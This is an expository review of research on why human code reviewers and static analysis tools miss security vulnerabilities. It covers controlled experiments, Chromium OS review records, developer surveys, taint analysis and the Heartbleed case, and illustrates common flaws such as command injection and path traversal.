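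Using several reviewers can compensate for individual misses. If each instructed reviewer has a 46 per cent chance of noticing the password leak, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 71 per cent with two reviewers and about 96 per cent with five. At the uninstructed rate of 3 per cent, it would take 23 reviewers to reach an even chance, though that rate is based on a single success. Real teams would do worse than this whenever their members have the same gaps in their knowledge, such as all believing that MD5 is safe.

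### Years of experience and security expertise

In the 2022 experiment, neither years of professional development nor years of Java experience predicted who would find either flaw, after controlling for the instructions and other differences between participants. Giving security-sensitive reviews to the most senior developers may therefore not solve the problem. Participants who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code were more likely to find the password in the log, as were those who spent longer on the review or had fewer interruptions.

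In the holiday experiment, too, years of experience did not predict success, but considering vulnerabilities while coding and frequently reviewing code did. Among the 30 developers who reviewed the web application, those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate.

A developer may write reports and payroll screens for fifteen years and learn little about security, because nobody attacks her code or tells her about an attack. The only uninstructed participant who found the password leak worked in a bank that emailed its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs, and he said this was why he noticed it. A colleague could have received the same warning in the first week of the job.

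Experience in security in particular may help reviewers find vulnerabilities. While designing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers, with five and two years of experience, to review a version of the code. Both engineers found both flaws before using the checklist.

The engineers knew that they were doing a security review, so the fair comparison is with the instructed groups rather than with the 21 per cent and 3 per cent of the uninstructed developers. The paper's totals imply that 43 of the 117 people in the instructed groups (37 per cent) found both flaws. Two people picked at random from those groups would both have succeeded about one time in seven, so the engineers' success is consistent with security expertise helping, but is weak evidence for it. A proper test would need a few dozen security specialists to review the same code as ordinary developers,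 under the same instructions.

None of these participants knew the code beforehand, so records from real projects are better evidence of whether a reviewer's experience with a program helps.

### Functions that look safe

Developers build most programs out of functions that other people wrote. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library or language offers. In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested whether developers notice "blindspots", which are easily overlooked security consequences of using some of these functions.

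In one study, 70 professional developers and 39 advanced students each read six short Java programs, called puzzles. Four puzzles contained a function with a blindspot, and the other two used functions safely. After reading each puzzle, participants answered an open question about what the program did and a multiple-choice question. For the blindspot puzzles, the multiple-choice question did not mention security, but participants had to see the security problem to answer correctly. For the other two, the question was about ordinary functionality.

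In one puzzle, a web application changes the date on its server by passing a command to the operating system:

```
run("DATE " + date)
```

The function works for any properly written date. But if the caller submits `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s`, the server changes the date and then shuts down. The correct answer was that the function "might do more than change the date". Thompson and Whittaker warned about this kind of flaw, in which software does something outside its specification.

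Developers did worse on the blindspot puzzles, where their odds of answering correctly were 0.44 times their odds on the other puzzles (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.63). A developer with a 50 per cent chance of solving an ordinary puzzle would have about a 31 per cent chance of solving one with a blindspot. Yet developers rated the two kinds of puzzle as equally difficult, clear and familiar, and were equally confident in their answers. Feeling unsure would therefore not help a reviewer decide which of these puzzles to check more carefully.

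This experiment is closer to a matched comparison than the holiday experiment, because the same people answered questions about functionality and about security. But Oliveira and colleagues compared puzzles that contained a security trap with ordinary puzzles that contained no flaw. People might do just as badly if the trap were a functional one, such as a date function that mixes up days and months.

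The boundary between the categories is also blurred. All four blindspot puzzles about encryption involve mistakes that corrupt or cut short the encrypted data. In one of them, the program does not close a stream properly, so nobody can decrypt the result into the original text. The owner of the data would call that a functional bug, and a test that encrypts and then decrypts a file would catch it.

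The disadvantage came mainly from functions that read and write files or other data. In the puzzles about encryption and text handling, developers did about as well with a blindspot as without one. This comparison is shaky, because only one of the puzzles without a blindspot was about text handling and only two were about encryption, and Oliveira and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. The text-handling result is therefore weak evidence that people recognise famous attacks, even though that group includes SQL and command injection.

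Brun, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Python, with a different set of 129 developers and 22 functions, in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (2023). Blindspots again reduced accuracy, and by more than in Java. In Java the effect had been greater in more complex code, but in Python it was greater in less complex code, so the explanation based on complexity did not hold up.

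Oliveira and colleagues again found no significant link between experience and solving the blindspot puzzles, whether they measured years of programming, technical knowledge or skill in Java. However, the estimate for years of programming is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Brun and colleagues concluded from the two experiments that experience and education alone do not overcome the problem, and that developers need tools to point out blindspots as they write code.

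### Attention, knowledge and context

Reviewers may miss a vulnerability because they aren't looking for one, wouldn't recognise it if they were, or don't know some fact about the system around the code, and each cause needs a different remedy.

There is strong evidence that reviewers miss vulnerabilities through inattention. When reviewers were told to look for security issues, detection of the password leak rose from 3 to 46 per cent. They learned almost nothing from the instruction itself, so most of the additional reviewers who found the leak must already have known enough to recognise it. In the holiday experiment, people who found the vulnerability only after the warning also described inattention. One wrote, "In the first review I was more inclined to look for code correctness".

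Developers may not realise how little attention they give security in code review. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on when reviewing code, and only 9 mentioned security, but once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

Explicitly asking for security also makes a difference when people write code. Naiakshina and colleagues, whose experiments Braz and colleagues summarise, asked 40 computer science students to program password storage. None of the 20 students whose task description did not mention security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 who were explicitly asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security. A later study with freelance developers also found that asking for security had a significant effect.

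Eight of those 20 students still failed, as did many instructed reviewers, which suggests that attention is only part of the explanation. An instructed reviewer could read the name "MD5" without recognizing that the hash function was broken, and 16 of the 41 people who had the instruction alone missed this flaw. Reviewers who missed it usually said that they lacked knowledge or experience, whereas instructed reviewers who missed the password leak mostly said that they had overlooked it. Training should therefore help more with flaws like the broken hash function, and slower reading with flaws like the password leak.

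The negative quantity is hard to place under either heading. Everyone knows what a negative number is, but 45 of the 66 people failed to connect it with an attack, even after the researchers had told them there was a vulnerability. Asked why, 10 of them mentioned a lack of attention and 6 a lack of knowledge or experience. They may have lacked the habit of imagining what a hostile user could gain from each input, which a lecture listing known vulnerabilities may not teach.

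These explanations deserve some caution because participants gave them after the researchers had shown them the flaw. People who have just learned that they missed something have to guess why, and inattention is less embarrassing to admit than ignorance. A better design would test knowledge separately, for example by asking every participant at the end of the session, before revealing any answers, which hash functions are suitable for passwords.

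The experiments provide the least evidence about context, because their designers removed most of it. They wrote short, self-contained programs in which a reviewer could recognise the vulnerability from the code shown. A few participants still tried to supply the missing context. One who missed the broken hash function had expected the program to be able to choose a different one elsewhere. Another pointed out that the seriousness of the log leak depends on the threat model, specifically who can read the logs and who can read the database. A third would have assumed that someone else was doing a separate security assessment.

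None of the results therefore applies directly to a flaw like the one in the clinic's record page. A reviewer must know the clinic's unwritten rule to recognise that flaw. An outsider told to look for security issues might still miss it, or might ask a question that exposes it. A developer who has worked for the clinic for years would know the rule, but could easily assume that another part of the program enforces it.

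### Writing code with an AI assistant

Early experiments on programmers with AI assistants gave conflicting results. Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 people programming tasks with security pitfalls, such as encrypting text and querying a database. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code overall than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. The students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than about 10 per cent higher than those without one.

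The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Suggested code for encrypting text can look right and run correctly while using an unsafe method. In the shopping list program, by contrast, the main danger was mishandling memory, a mistake the students could easily make without help.

Both teams used versions of OpenAI's Codex, a code-writing model from 2021, so the error rates they measured are now only of historical interest. The finding about misplaced confidence may stay relevant for longer, because it concerns people rather than a particular model. But both experiments studied people who were writing the code themselves, with the model giving one suggestion at a time. Checking a finished change from a coding agent is closer to the task in the holiday and registration experiments, except that an agent can produce far more than 160 lines.

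### A matched comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a flaw being a vulnerability. To do that, an experimenter would need pairs of flaws that are alike in everything else. The holiday program could supply one, in the line that decides whether to refuse a request:

```
correct:         if days < 1 or days > remaining: refuse
functional bug:  if days < 1 or days >= remaining: refuse
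vulnerability:   if days > remaining: refuse
```

The functional bug prevents an employee from taking all her remaining days of leave, while the vulnerability lets her request minus five days and gain five. Both are small mistakes in the same condition, and a reviewer needs no special knowledge to understand either.

The experimenter would randomly assign each participant one of the faulty versions and one of three instructions: review the code as usual, look for functional errors, or look for security issues. If participants found the functional bug more often than the vulnerability when reviewing as usual, but found both equally often when told to look for the right kind of flaw, the difference would be due to attention. If a gap remained when they were told what to look for, vulnerabilities of this kind would be inherently harder to recognise. Some participants should also receive the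 correct version, to measure how many false alarms each instruction produces.

One pair would not be enough, since the holiday experiment found rates of 65 and 21 per cent for two vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. The experiment would also have to be larger than earlier ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 35 per cent, a researcher needs about 170 people in each of two groups. Each group alone would be larger than the whole sample in either of Braz and her colleagues' experiments.

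## What project records, surveys and interviews show

In experiments, reviewers usually examine unfamiliar programs. Large open-source projects publish their code reviews, including the comments and many of the later fixes, so researchers can see what reviewers noticed in code they had worked on for years. Surveys and interviews show what developers and security specialists believe they do, but neither they nor the project records include flaws that nobody has found.

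### Caught and missed flaws in Chromium OS

Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's ChromeOS, requires other developers to review every change. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared the project's reviews that caught a security flaw with those that missed one.

The researchers collected the two groups in different ways. To find flaws that reviewers had caught, they searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 keywords such as "overflow", "race" and "attack". This produced 7,572 comments, many of them irrelevant, such as a question about whether the setting "overflow: hidden" hides scroll bars. They read the comments and kept a review only if the reviewer had pointed to a possible vulnerability, the code looked vulnerable to them too, and the author of the change had admitted the flaw or made the recommended repair. This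 left 516 reviews.

To find security flaws that reviewers had missed, the researchers started with 239 repaired security defects that had usable records in the project's bug tracker. They used the version-control history, which shows the last change to each line of a file, to trace each repair back to the changes that had introduced the flaw, and checked the results by hand. They found 374 such changes, all of which reviewers had approved.

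Medical researchers use this design, called a case-control study, to compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Researchers who use it choose their subjects by outcome, so the ratio of 516 to 374 is not a detection rate. Neither number would change if Chromium OS contained another 10,000 vulnerabilities that reviewers had missed and nobody had found since.

The design is better suited to comparing kinds of flaw. These are ten of the fifteen kinds that Paul and colleagues distinguished:

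| Kind of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Improper synchronisation | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Memory buffer error | 42 | 16 | 72% |
| Exposure of a resource to the wrong party | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
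| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function by its name, such as C's strcpy, which copies text without checking that it fits. Using memory after its release is harder to spot because the code that releases the memory may be in a different file from the code that still uses it. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding much more of it.

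The low figure for access control is unsurprising, since flaws like the one in the clinic's record page break a rule that is not in the code. But reviewers also missed 62 of the 65 examples of using memory after its release, which breaks a generic rule. Knowing a rule helps a human reviewer little when the evidence of a violation is split between two distant places in the code.

Four kinds of flaw in the table can make a program freeze, crash or slow down for ordinary users: poor synchronisation, race conditions (errors that depend on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first), unreleased resources, and the mishandling of errors and other exceptional conditions. Reviewers caught 58 cases of mishandling and missed 22. Together, the four kinds make up 60 per cent of the caught flaws but only 13 per cent of the missed ones. By contrast, a program with faulty access control can work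 perfectly for every honest user. Reviewers may therefore be catching mainly the vulnerabilities that are also functional bugs, which they could do without thinking about an attacker. Paul and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they classified flaws by kind without recording which would have caused a malfunction.

The way the study collected flaws probably exaggerates the differences. Its keywords included "race", "leak", "crash" and "strcpy", so the search was good at finding comments about the kinds of flaw that reviewers seem to catch. If a reviewer overlooks a harmless call to strcpy, nobody is likely to file a security report about it, so it never enters the missed group. The figure of 100 per cent therefore does not mean that reviewers notice every dangerous function. Still, the choice of keywords alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 95 to 5 per cent.

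### Which reviews catch flaws

Paul and colleagues also measured 18 features of each review, such as its length and the experience of the people involved. They dropped six that largely duplicated others and fitted a logistic regression, which uses the remaining 12 to estimate the chance that a review belongs to the group that caught its flaw.

The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.914. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen review that caught its flaw than to a randomly chosen one that missed it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Paul and colleagues report the AUC for the same reviews to which they fitted the model, so it would probably be lower for new ones. A high AUC also does not show that any feature causes reviewers to catch flaws, since a model can score well by picking up differences in how the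 researchers collected the two groups.

The number of directories that a change touched was the strongest predictor. Taken at face value, each additional directory multiplied the odds of catching the flaw by 0.76, so the odds were about a quarter as high for a change that touched five more directories. This may be because large, scattered changes are hard to understand. However, when several earlier changes could have introduced a flaw, the tracing method tended to select those responsible for most of the repaired lines, which may have put too many large changes in the missed group.

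The odds of catching a vulnerability in a change were 4.55 times as high if the change was itself a bug fix. Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers are more careful with such changes. Longer reviews also caught more vulnerabilities, but this could be because a reviewer who finds one lengthens the review by asking for a repair.

The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Perhaps the project's reviewers shared the same gaps in knowledge, or each relied on the others to check. The project may also have assigned more reviewers to difficult changes, which would hide a real benefit from having more of them.

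### Why experienced reviewers missed more

Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to catch a flaw. The model's odds ratio is 0.99 for each earlier review. Over 100 reviews, that would multiply the odds by about 0.37, although the rounding of 0.99 allows anything from 0.22 to 0.61. Even that range is only a rough guide, because the model fitted a curve to this feature.

Paul and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Reviewers who handle many changes may tire of reviewing and become less careful, or they may have less time for each change. In both cases the cause is workload, so reviewers with the same experience but fewer changes to review should do better. The third explanation is that security takes special skills that people do not acquire by reviewing ordinary changes. That would explain why experience did not help, but not why it was associated with more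 misses.

The association could also arise even if experience did no harm. A sensible project gives its hardest changes to its most experienced reviewers, who may miss more flaws as a result. The model controlled for the complexity of the code and the number of directories, but not for how well hidden each flaw was. It also left out the date of the review. Reviewers gain experience over time, so if more of the missed flaws came from later years, the association would partly reflect the date rather than experience.

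Experienced reviewers might also phrase their comments differently. A newcomer may write "possible buffer overflow", while a reviewer with ten years' experience writes "check the length first", which contains none of the keywords. The second reviewer also caught the flaw, but the comment would not be in the data. A fairer test would follow the same reviewers over time, or assign similar changes to reviewers at random.

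Experience with the particular file gave the opposite result. Reviewers who had taken part in more of the file's previous reviews were more likely to catch a flaw. The odds were 1.83 times as high for someone who had reviewed all of the earlier changes as for someone who had reviewed none. Reviewers also caught more flaws when they and the author had reviewed each other's code more times. These associations have many of the same weaknesses, but they suggest that a team choosing a reviewer for sensitive code should prefer someone who knows that code over someone who has simply done many reviews.

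### How often reviewers mention security

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, searched 432,585 review comments from four projects. Two belong to OpenStack, which provides software for running cloud services, and two to Qt, a toolkit for building graphical applications. The researchers used an expanded version of the Chromium keyword list to select 20,995 comments to read, and judged that 614 of these identified a security defect, or about one in 700 of all the comments searched.

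Reviewers raised 539 of the 614 defects, and developers raised the rest. Of the defects reviewers raised, 39 per cent were race conditions, 23 per cent were crashes and 11 per cent were resource leaks. As in Chromium OS, most were of kinds that can also disturb ordinary users. Only 31 concerned improper access and 8 cross-site scripting, and none was an SQL injection. Yu and colleagues point out that these projects mostly provide infrastructure for other programs and deal less directly with users' input, so they may simply contain few injection flaws.

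How rare security comments are depends on what counts as one. In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) read random samples of 400 comments each from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. Only 4 comments on OpenSSL and 2 on PHP explicitly mentioned a vulnerability, but 84 and 67 mentioned a coding weakness that could lead to one. For example, one OpenSSL reviewer warned that bad things would happen if the program freed an object while other code was still using it. Chromium OS reviewers nearly always missed this kind of flaw. The OpenSSL reviewer described it without mentioning an attacker, which suggests that reviewers may prevent vulnerabilities while thinking only about whether the code works.

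In the same samples, searching for the keywords used in earlier studies found only about a fifth of the comments that mentioned a weakness. Some of the missed comments may have had little to do with security, but studies that rely on keywords probably greatly undercount the security problems reviewers catch.

For their main study, Charoenwet and colleagues used software to rank 135,560 comments by how closely they resembled descriptions of 40 categories of weakness. They read the 6,146 highest-ranked comments and found 330 that raised a legitimate security concern. They then checked 800 of the remaining comments and found five that were relevant, a number they considered insignificant. At that rate, however, the roughly 129,000 unread comments would contain about 800 relevant ones. An estimate based on five comments is imprecise, but the search probably missed more relevant comments than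 it found.

The kinds of concern that reviewers raised in the two projects did not match the vulnerabilities people later reported. Memory buffer errors made up 21 per cent of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities but only 4 per cent of its reviewers' concerns. In PHP, the shares were 29 and 3 per cent. Charoenwet and colleagues suggest that reviewers overlook these errors. But the figures would look the same if outsiders had searched the released programs especially hard for memory errors, or if reviewers had described them in words the ranking software did not recognise. In Chromium OS, reviewers caught 72 per cent of the memory buffer errors that the researchers collected, so the low shares in OpenSSL and PHP are weak evidence that reviewers in general cannot spot them.

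### What happens after a reviewer objects

A vulnerability can reach users even after a reviewer notices it. Charoenwet and colleagues merged comments that raised the same concern about the same change, then followed the resulting 309 concerns to their outcome. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

| Outcome | OpenSSL (188 concerns) | PHP (121 concerns) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fixed it in the same change | 70 (37%) | 45 (37%) |
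| Developer tried to fix it, but the project did not accept the change | 8 (4%) | 3 (2%) |
| Participants agreed to fix it in another change | 20 (11%) | 22 (18%) |
| Participants could not agree on a solution | 36 (19%) | 22 (18%) |
| Discussion showed that it was a false alarm | 25 (13%) | 10 (8%) |
| Participants accepted it as a design choice | 24 (13%) | 8 (7%) |
| Nobody responded | 5 (3%) | 11 (9%) |

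In 23 of the 58 cases without an agreed solution, the project accepted the change anyway, with no evidence that anyone had dealt with the concern. A reviewer may therefore have noticed a vulnerability that still ended up in released software.

The table also gives a rough estimate of reviewers' false positives, which the code review experiments by Braz and her colleagues did not measure. About one concern in nine was a false alarm, a rate most people would find acceptable. This estimate could be too low, because developers may make harmless but unnecessary repairs to avoid an argument, or too high, because they sometimes talk reviewers out of valid concerns.

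Yu and colleagues report a better outcome for OpenStack and Qt, where developers resolved 66 per cent of the defects that reviewers raised. The results differ partly because Yu and colleagues counted a defect as resolved if the developer abandoned the whole change, which kept the flaw out of the program, whereas Charoenwet and colleagues did not count rejected changes as successful repairs.

Proposing a specific solution also seems to help. Developers resolved 81 per cent of defects when the reviewer proposed one, but only 60 per cent when the reviewer pointed out the defect without saying what to do. Reviewers may propose solutions more often for defects that are easy to fix, so the proposals may help less than these figures suggest.

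In 97 cases, developers left a defect in place and the discussion gave a reason. The most common reason, in 44 cases, was that the developers or reviewers thought the defect not worth fixing at the time. Another 33 cases ended in disagreement. One Qt developer declined a fix because it would have added a great deal of code to a short example program. Such decisions can be reasonable, but they depend on a guess about who might attack the program, and those guessing are seldom security specialists.

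### Why old vulnerabilities are not always hard to find

Four vulnerabilities in scp, a program for copying files between computers, were 36 years old when a security tester made them public in January 2019. Vulnerabilities can remain in code that long for reasons other than being extremely hard to find.

The time a vulnerability goes undetected is a poor measure of how hard it is to find unless one also knows how much people searched, which project records rarely show. Suppose a vulnerability takes an average of 10,000 hours of searching to find. It will last about two years if people spend 5,000 hours a year looking for flaws in that program, but about 40 years if they spend 250 hours a year.

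Flaws that fewer inputs trigger also tend to last longer. The tester found the flaws in scp by constructing a malicious file, which people who copy only their own files might never make.

According to *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), the time between a product's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability depends mainly on how familiar people are with the system, and less on intrinsic properties such as the quality of the software. The study concludes that vulnerabilities have different properties from other software defects, at least in the first phase of a product's life. This makes sense because users run into functional bugs as soon as they use a new program, while an attacker first has to learn how it works. Reused code also contributed heavily to how many vulnerabilities people found and how quickly they found them. Attackers may have studied the old code in a new product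 for years, which gives them a head start.

Lifetime figures also cover only vulnerabilities that somebody has found. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, for example, is a large study by Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues of how, when and in what circumstances developers introduce known vulnerabilities. In any such study, flaws in code written six years ago cannot have recorded lifetimes of more than six years, and the flaws that will last longest are missing because nobody has found them yet. Average lifetimes can also rise when flaws become easier to find. If a project finally searches its oldest code thoroughly, the average age of the flaws it repairs that year will jump.

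### What developers say gets in the way

Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182. In the survey, 51 per cent of respondents found it challenging to ensure security during code review, compared with 37 per cent for other development work.

When respondents described the obstacles in their own words, 44 mentioned a lack of security knowledge or training, more than any other obstacle. Nine said that vulnerabilities are subtle and easy to overlook, and another nine comments were about not knowing enough of the system around the change. Eight people mentioned third-party libraries, whose code a reviewer may never see. Only six blamed a lack of time. Some respondents thought that review is the wrong place to find flaws that come from how parts of a program interact, because a reviewer sees only a small part of it.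 The Chromium OS records support this view, since reviewers there mostly missed the flaws that required wider context.

Seven of the ten developers interviewed assumed that some other component or team was taking care of security. This was an obstacle, although they did not describe it as one. A front-end developer, who worked on what users see, thought security was more a matter for the back end, which handles the data, while a back-end developer felt unqualified to check the front end. Two others worried little because their code was for internal use. Each assumption is reasonable by itself, but an employee's request for minus five days of leave goes unchecked if the front end and back end each rely on the other to check it.

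In the survey, 166 of the 182 respondents agreed that ensuring security is part of a developer's job. That figure is somewhat suspect, because the same people had rarely mentioned security before they were asked about it. Self-reports are better evidence of what developers believe they should do than of what they actually do. They are also poor evidence about the most difficult flaws, because developers can't describe what hid a vulnerability they still don't know about.

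Developers often can't rely on a security specialist to review their changes. Only 21 respondents said that security experts do this, although 85 worked for a company or project with a dedicated security team.

### How specialists work

Little research has studied people who find vulnerabilities for a living. *Game of detections* (2016), a study of people who had reported buffer overflows, SQL injections and cross-site scripting, noted that there was little or no information on what happens when someone detects a vulnerability. Thomas (2018), in *Security Code Review with Static Analysis Techniques*, interviewed 32 application security experts from 27 organisations about their daily work. He found them through personal contacts, conferences and interviewees' recommendations, so they may not be typical.

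These experts worked in separate security groups and usually began after the developers had finished a change. Twenty-five said developers in their organisations reviewed and tested code without them, and that security was rarely the focus. Developers who assume the security team will find vulnerabilities are therefore partly right, but the team may not examine the code until long after the review.

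All of the experts used both static analysis and dynamic analysis, which examines a program while it runs. Thirty also frequently read code by hand, and they read it differently from an ordinary reviewer. A developer reviewing a change starts from the code and asks whether it does what the author intended. One expert described starting from a list of protections that the application ought to have. He would look for its defence against forged requests, then for the way it encodes data and handles database queries. He could therefore notice that a protection was missing even when no line of the code looked wrong. This approach suits flaws such as the missing check on the clinic's record page, although the specialist still has to learn the clinic's rules from someone.

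Thomas did not measure how many more vulnerabilities specialists find this way. The specialists said that the volume of code limited how much they could read. In one organisation, they reviewed high-risk projects every year, medium-risk projects every two years and low-risk projects every three. If a developer there adds a vulnerability to a low-risk project just after a review, nearly three years could pass before a specialist looks for it, even if it is obvious.

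Specialists then have to persuade someone else to fix the vulnerability. Nine described developers who could not see why a vulnerability was serious when the demonstration of it was harmless. To prove that a page is open to cross-site scripting, a tester often makes it display an alert box. One expert said that developers see the box and ask where the vulnerability is, because the page otherwise works as it should. An attacker could replace the box with a fake login form that steals passwords.

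## Static analysis and what it misses

The specialists Thomas interviewed had more code than they could read. A static analysis tool can check a whole program every night, but it finds only what its rules describe, and toolmakers usually write those rules without having seen the program.

### From source text to an alarm

The simplest tools search for suspicious function names. Flawfinder, a free tool for C and C++, reports calls to functions, such as strcpy, that have often caused vulnerabilities, and estimates the risk of each call from its arguments. More sophisticated tools first build a model of what the program does.

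Parsing turns the program's text into a tree. In the archive function, the line that joins the folder and the entry's name becomes an assignment, with the variable "target" on one side and a call with two arguments on the other. The tool then builds a control-flow graph, in which arrows lead from each statement to those that can run next. An "if" has two arrows out of it. The last statement of the archive loop has an arrow back to the top, because an archive can contain many entries.

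Data-flow analysis carries facts along these arrows. In taint analysis, the fact is which variables may hold data that an attacker controls, and the rules are of three main kinds. A source is a place where untrusted data enters, a sink is an operation that such data could turn to harm, and a sanitising function makes data safe for a particular sink. (Sanitising functions are unrelated to the sanitizers used in testing.) For each statement s, the tool computes two sets of tainted variables:

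in(s) = the union of out(p) over every statement p that can run just before s

out(s) = (in(s) − variables that s overwrites) ∪ variables that s taints

The original archive function needs only three steps:

| Statement | Rule that applies | Tainted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Take the next entry from the archive | An uploaded archive is a source | archive, entry |
| target = join(folder, entry.name) | A path is tainted if any part of it is | archive, entry, target |
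| write(target, entry.data) | The path given to "write" is a sink | alarm |

Because of the loop, the tool repeats the calculation until the sets stop changing. They must eventually stop, since they only grow and the program has a finite number of variables. Because of the union, the tool treats a variable as tainted at a statement if it is tainted on any route there, even if it is clean on another.

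The second rule in the table is a summary of "join". Tools use such summaries to follow data from one function into another without reanalysing each function at every call. If a tool cannot examine a library's code, somebody has to write the summaries of its functions by hand.

### A wrong rule about a cleaning function

Suppose a developer tries to repair the archive function with one of the weak fixes on MITRE's list:

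```
name = clean(entry.name)          # deletes the first "../"
target = join(folder, name)
```

If the tool's rules list "clean" as a sanitising function, the tool stops treating the variable "name" as tainted and drops the alarm. An attacker can still get through by adding one more "../", so this is a false negative. The developer is now worse off than before, because the report tells her there is no problem.

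The correct repair can cause the opposite error, a false positive. The comparison makes the code safe by sending bad paths to an error message before they reach "write", but no function in the repair cleans the name. A tool that records only which functions the data has passed through will therefore keep reporting a vulnerability.

To drop the alarm correctly, the tool must establish that the program reaches "write" only after the comparison succeeds, and that a successful comparison means the path is safe. A rule that accepts any comparison with the folder's name would also accept the faulty version without the final slash.

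Whether data is safe also depends on where it is used. A function that neutralises quotation marks may make data safe for a database query but not for a file path, because it leaves ".." untouched.

Taint analysis covers only some types of weakness, as *ARQ* (2026) points out, and most classes of C and C++ vulnerability require reasoning about how long memory remains valid and whether two pointers refer to the same place. For example, a program can use memory after releasing it even when no untrusted data is involved. The tool then has to work out which release can run before which use, which reviewers in Chromium OS failed to do.

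### Soundness and its price

An analysis is sound for a property if it raises an alarm for every program that can break that property. If a sound tool raises no alarm, it has proved that the program is free of that kind of flaw, provided its assumptions, such as those about libraries, are correct. Because of Rice's theorem, a sound tool that always finishes must also flag some safe programs.

These false positives come from details that the tool leaves out to keep the calculation manageable. A common simplification is to store only the smallest and largest value that each number can have:

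```
buffer = allocate(n)              # n is between 0 and 65,535
copy(buffer, input, n)
```

Suppose a program allocates a buffer of n bytes and then copies n bytes into it, where n can be anything from 0 to 65,535. The copy cannot overflow the buffer, because both sizes are the same n. But if the tool stores only the range of each size, it cannot rule out a copy of 65,535 bytes into a zero-byte buffer, so it must raise an alarm. A tool could record that the two sizes are equal, but tracking such relationships among thousands of variables takes time and memory.

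The computer scientist John Regehr contrasts two analysers for C. Frama-C, in the mode he describes, is sound and keeps reporting a possible flaw until it can prove the flaw absent, but it needs a great deal of help from its users. Coverity, a commercial tool, is unsound by design so that it can handle huge quantities of code. *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* (Miller, Kupsch and colleagues, 2016) lists, among the reasons tools fail to report flaws, that they guess at likely values and deliberately withhold uncertain results to reduce false positives.

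Giving up soundness is reasonable for a team with a million lines of old code, but the tool's report looks the same whether it analysed a function thoroughly or stopped halfway. Miller and colleagues propose that tools should score each part of a program by how hard it is to analyse. They acknowledge that vendors might be reluctant to do this because advertising a product's blind spots is bad marketing.

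### Heartbleed

In 2014, Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became the best-known example of what static analysis can miss. *The Role of Static Analysis in Heartbleed* (Sass, 2015) reports that the flaw affected more than half a million websites.

OpenSSL let either end of a connection check that the other was still there. One computer sends a short text with its length, and the other sends the same text back. Simplified, the code for replying was:

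```
length = two_byte_number(message)      # the sender's claim, 0 to 65,535
reply = allocate(1 + 2 + length + 16)
copy(reply.text, message.text, length)
```

The server's reply needs one byte for its type, two for the length, room for the text and 16 bytes of padding. If a client sends "bird" and the number 4, it gets "bird" back. If it sends "bird" and the number 60,000, the server makes a reply big enough for 60,000 bytes of text and copies that many, starting at the "b". The first four came from the client, and the other 59,996 are whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include another user's password.

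The fix checks the claimed length against the size of the message received. If 1 + 2 + length + 16 is more than the number of bytes received, the server discards the message. A genuine "bird" message needs 23 bytes, while a message with a claimed length of 60,000 would need 60,019.

Miller and colleagues tried several tools on the vulnerable code, and none found the flaw. They also knew of no other tool that had found it before its disclosure. Yet the flaw looks like an ideal case for taint analysis, because a length from the network controls a copy without being checked first.

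Coverity missed Heartbleed because the source was too far from the sink. It already treated data from the operating system's "read" function as tainted, but in OpenSSL that data travelled a long way before the copy. Regehr first guessed that Coverity lost track of it behind two layers of pointers. He also tested whether OpenSSL's own memory management was interfering with the analysis. When he replaced it with the standard functions, Coverity reported 173 more defects, but not Heartbleed. After speaking to Coverity's chief technology officer, he confirmed in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed* that the route from the network to the copy was too complicated for the tool.

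Trail of Bits' *Using Static Analysis and Clang To Find Heartbleed* (2014) adds that OpenSSL is a large state machine, a program whose next action depends on the messages it has already received. An analyser must either follow those states through the whole program or have a note in the code that marks where outside data arrives. Another vendor, GrammaTech, had a tool that could follow data from the network, but the company did not use that analysis because it was too slow. The tool found Heartbleed once GrammaTech turned the analysis on for the right section of code, according to Miller and colleagues, but nobody knew which section that was before the disclosure.

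Coverity's engineers found a way for the tool to detect Heartbleed without following the data from the network. Networks send the most significant byte of a number first, while many processors store it last, so programs often swap the bytes of numbers that arrive from outside. OpenSSL did this to the length just before the copy. *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, from Black Duck, the company that now sells Coverity, describes a new rule that treats byte-swapped numbers as tainted. The tool reports the code only if the program also recombines the bytes into a larger number and uses it somewhere dangerous, such as the length of a copy. The rule flagged Heartbleed and a handful of other places in OpenSSL, which the engineers hoped were false positives but had not finished checking.

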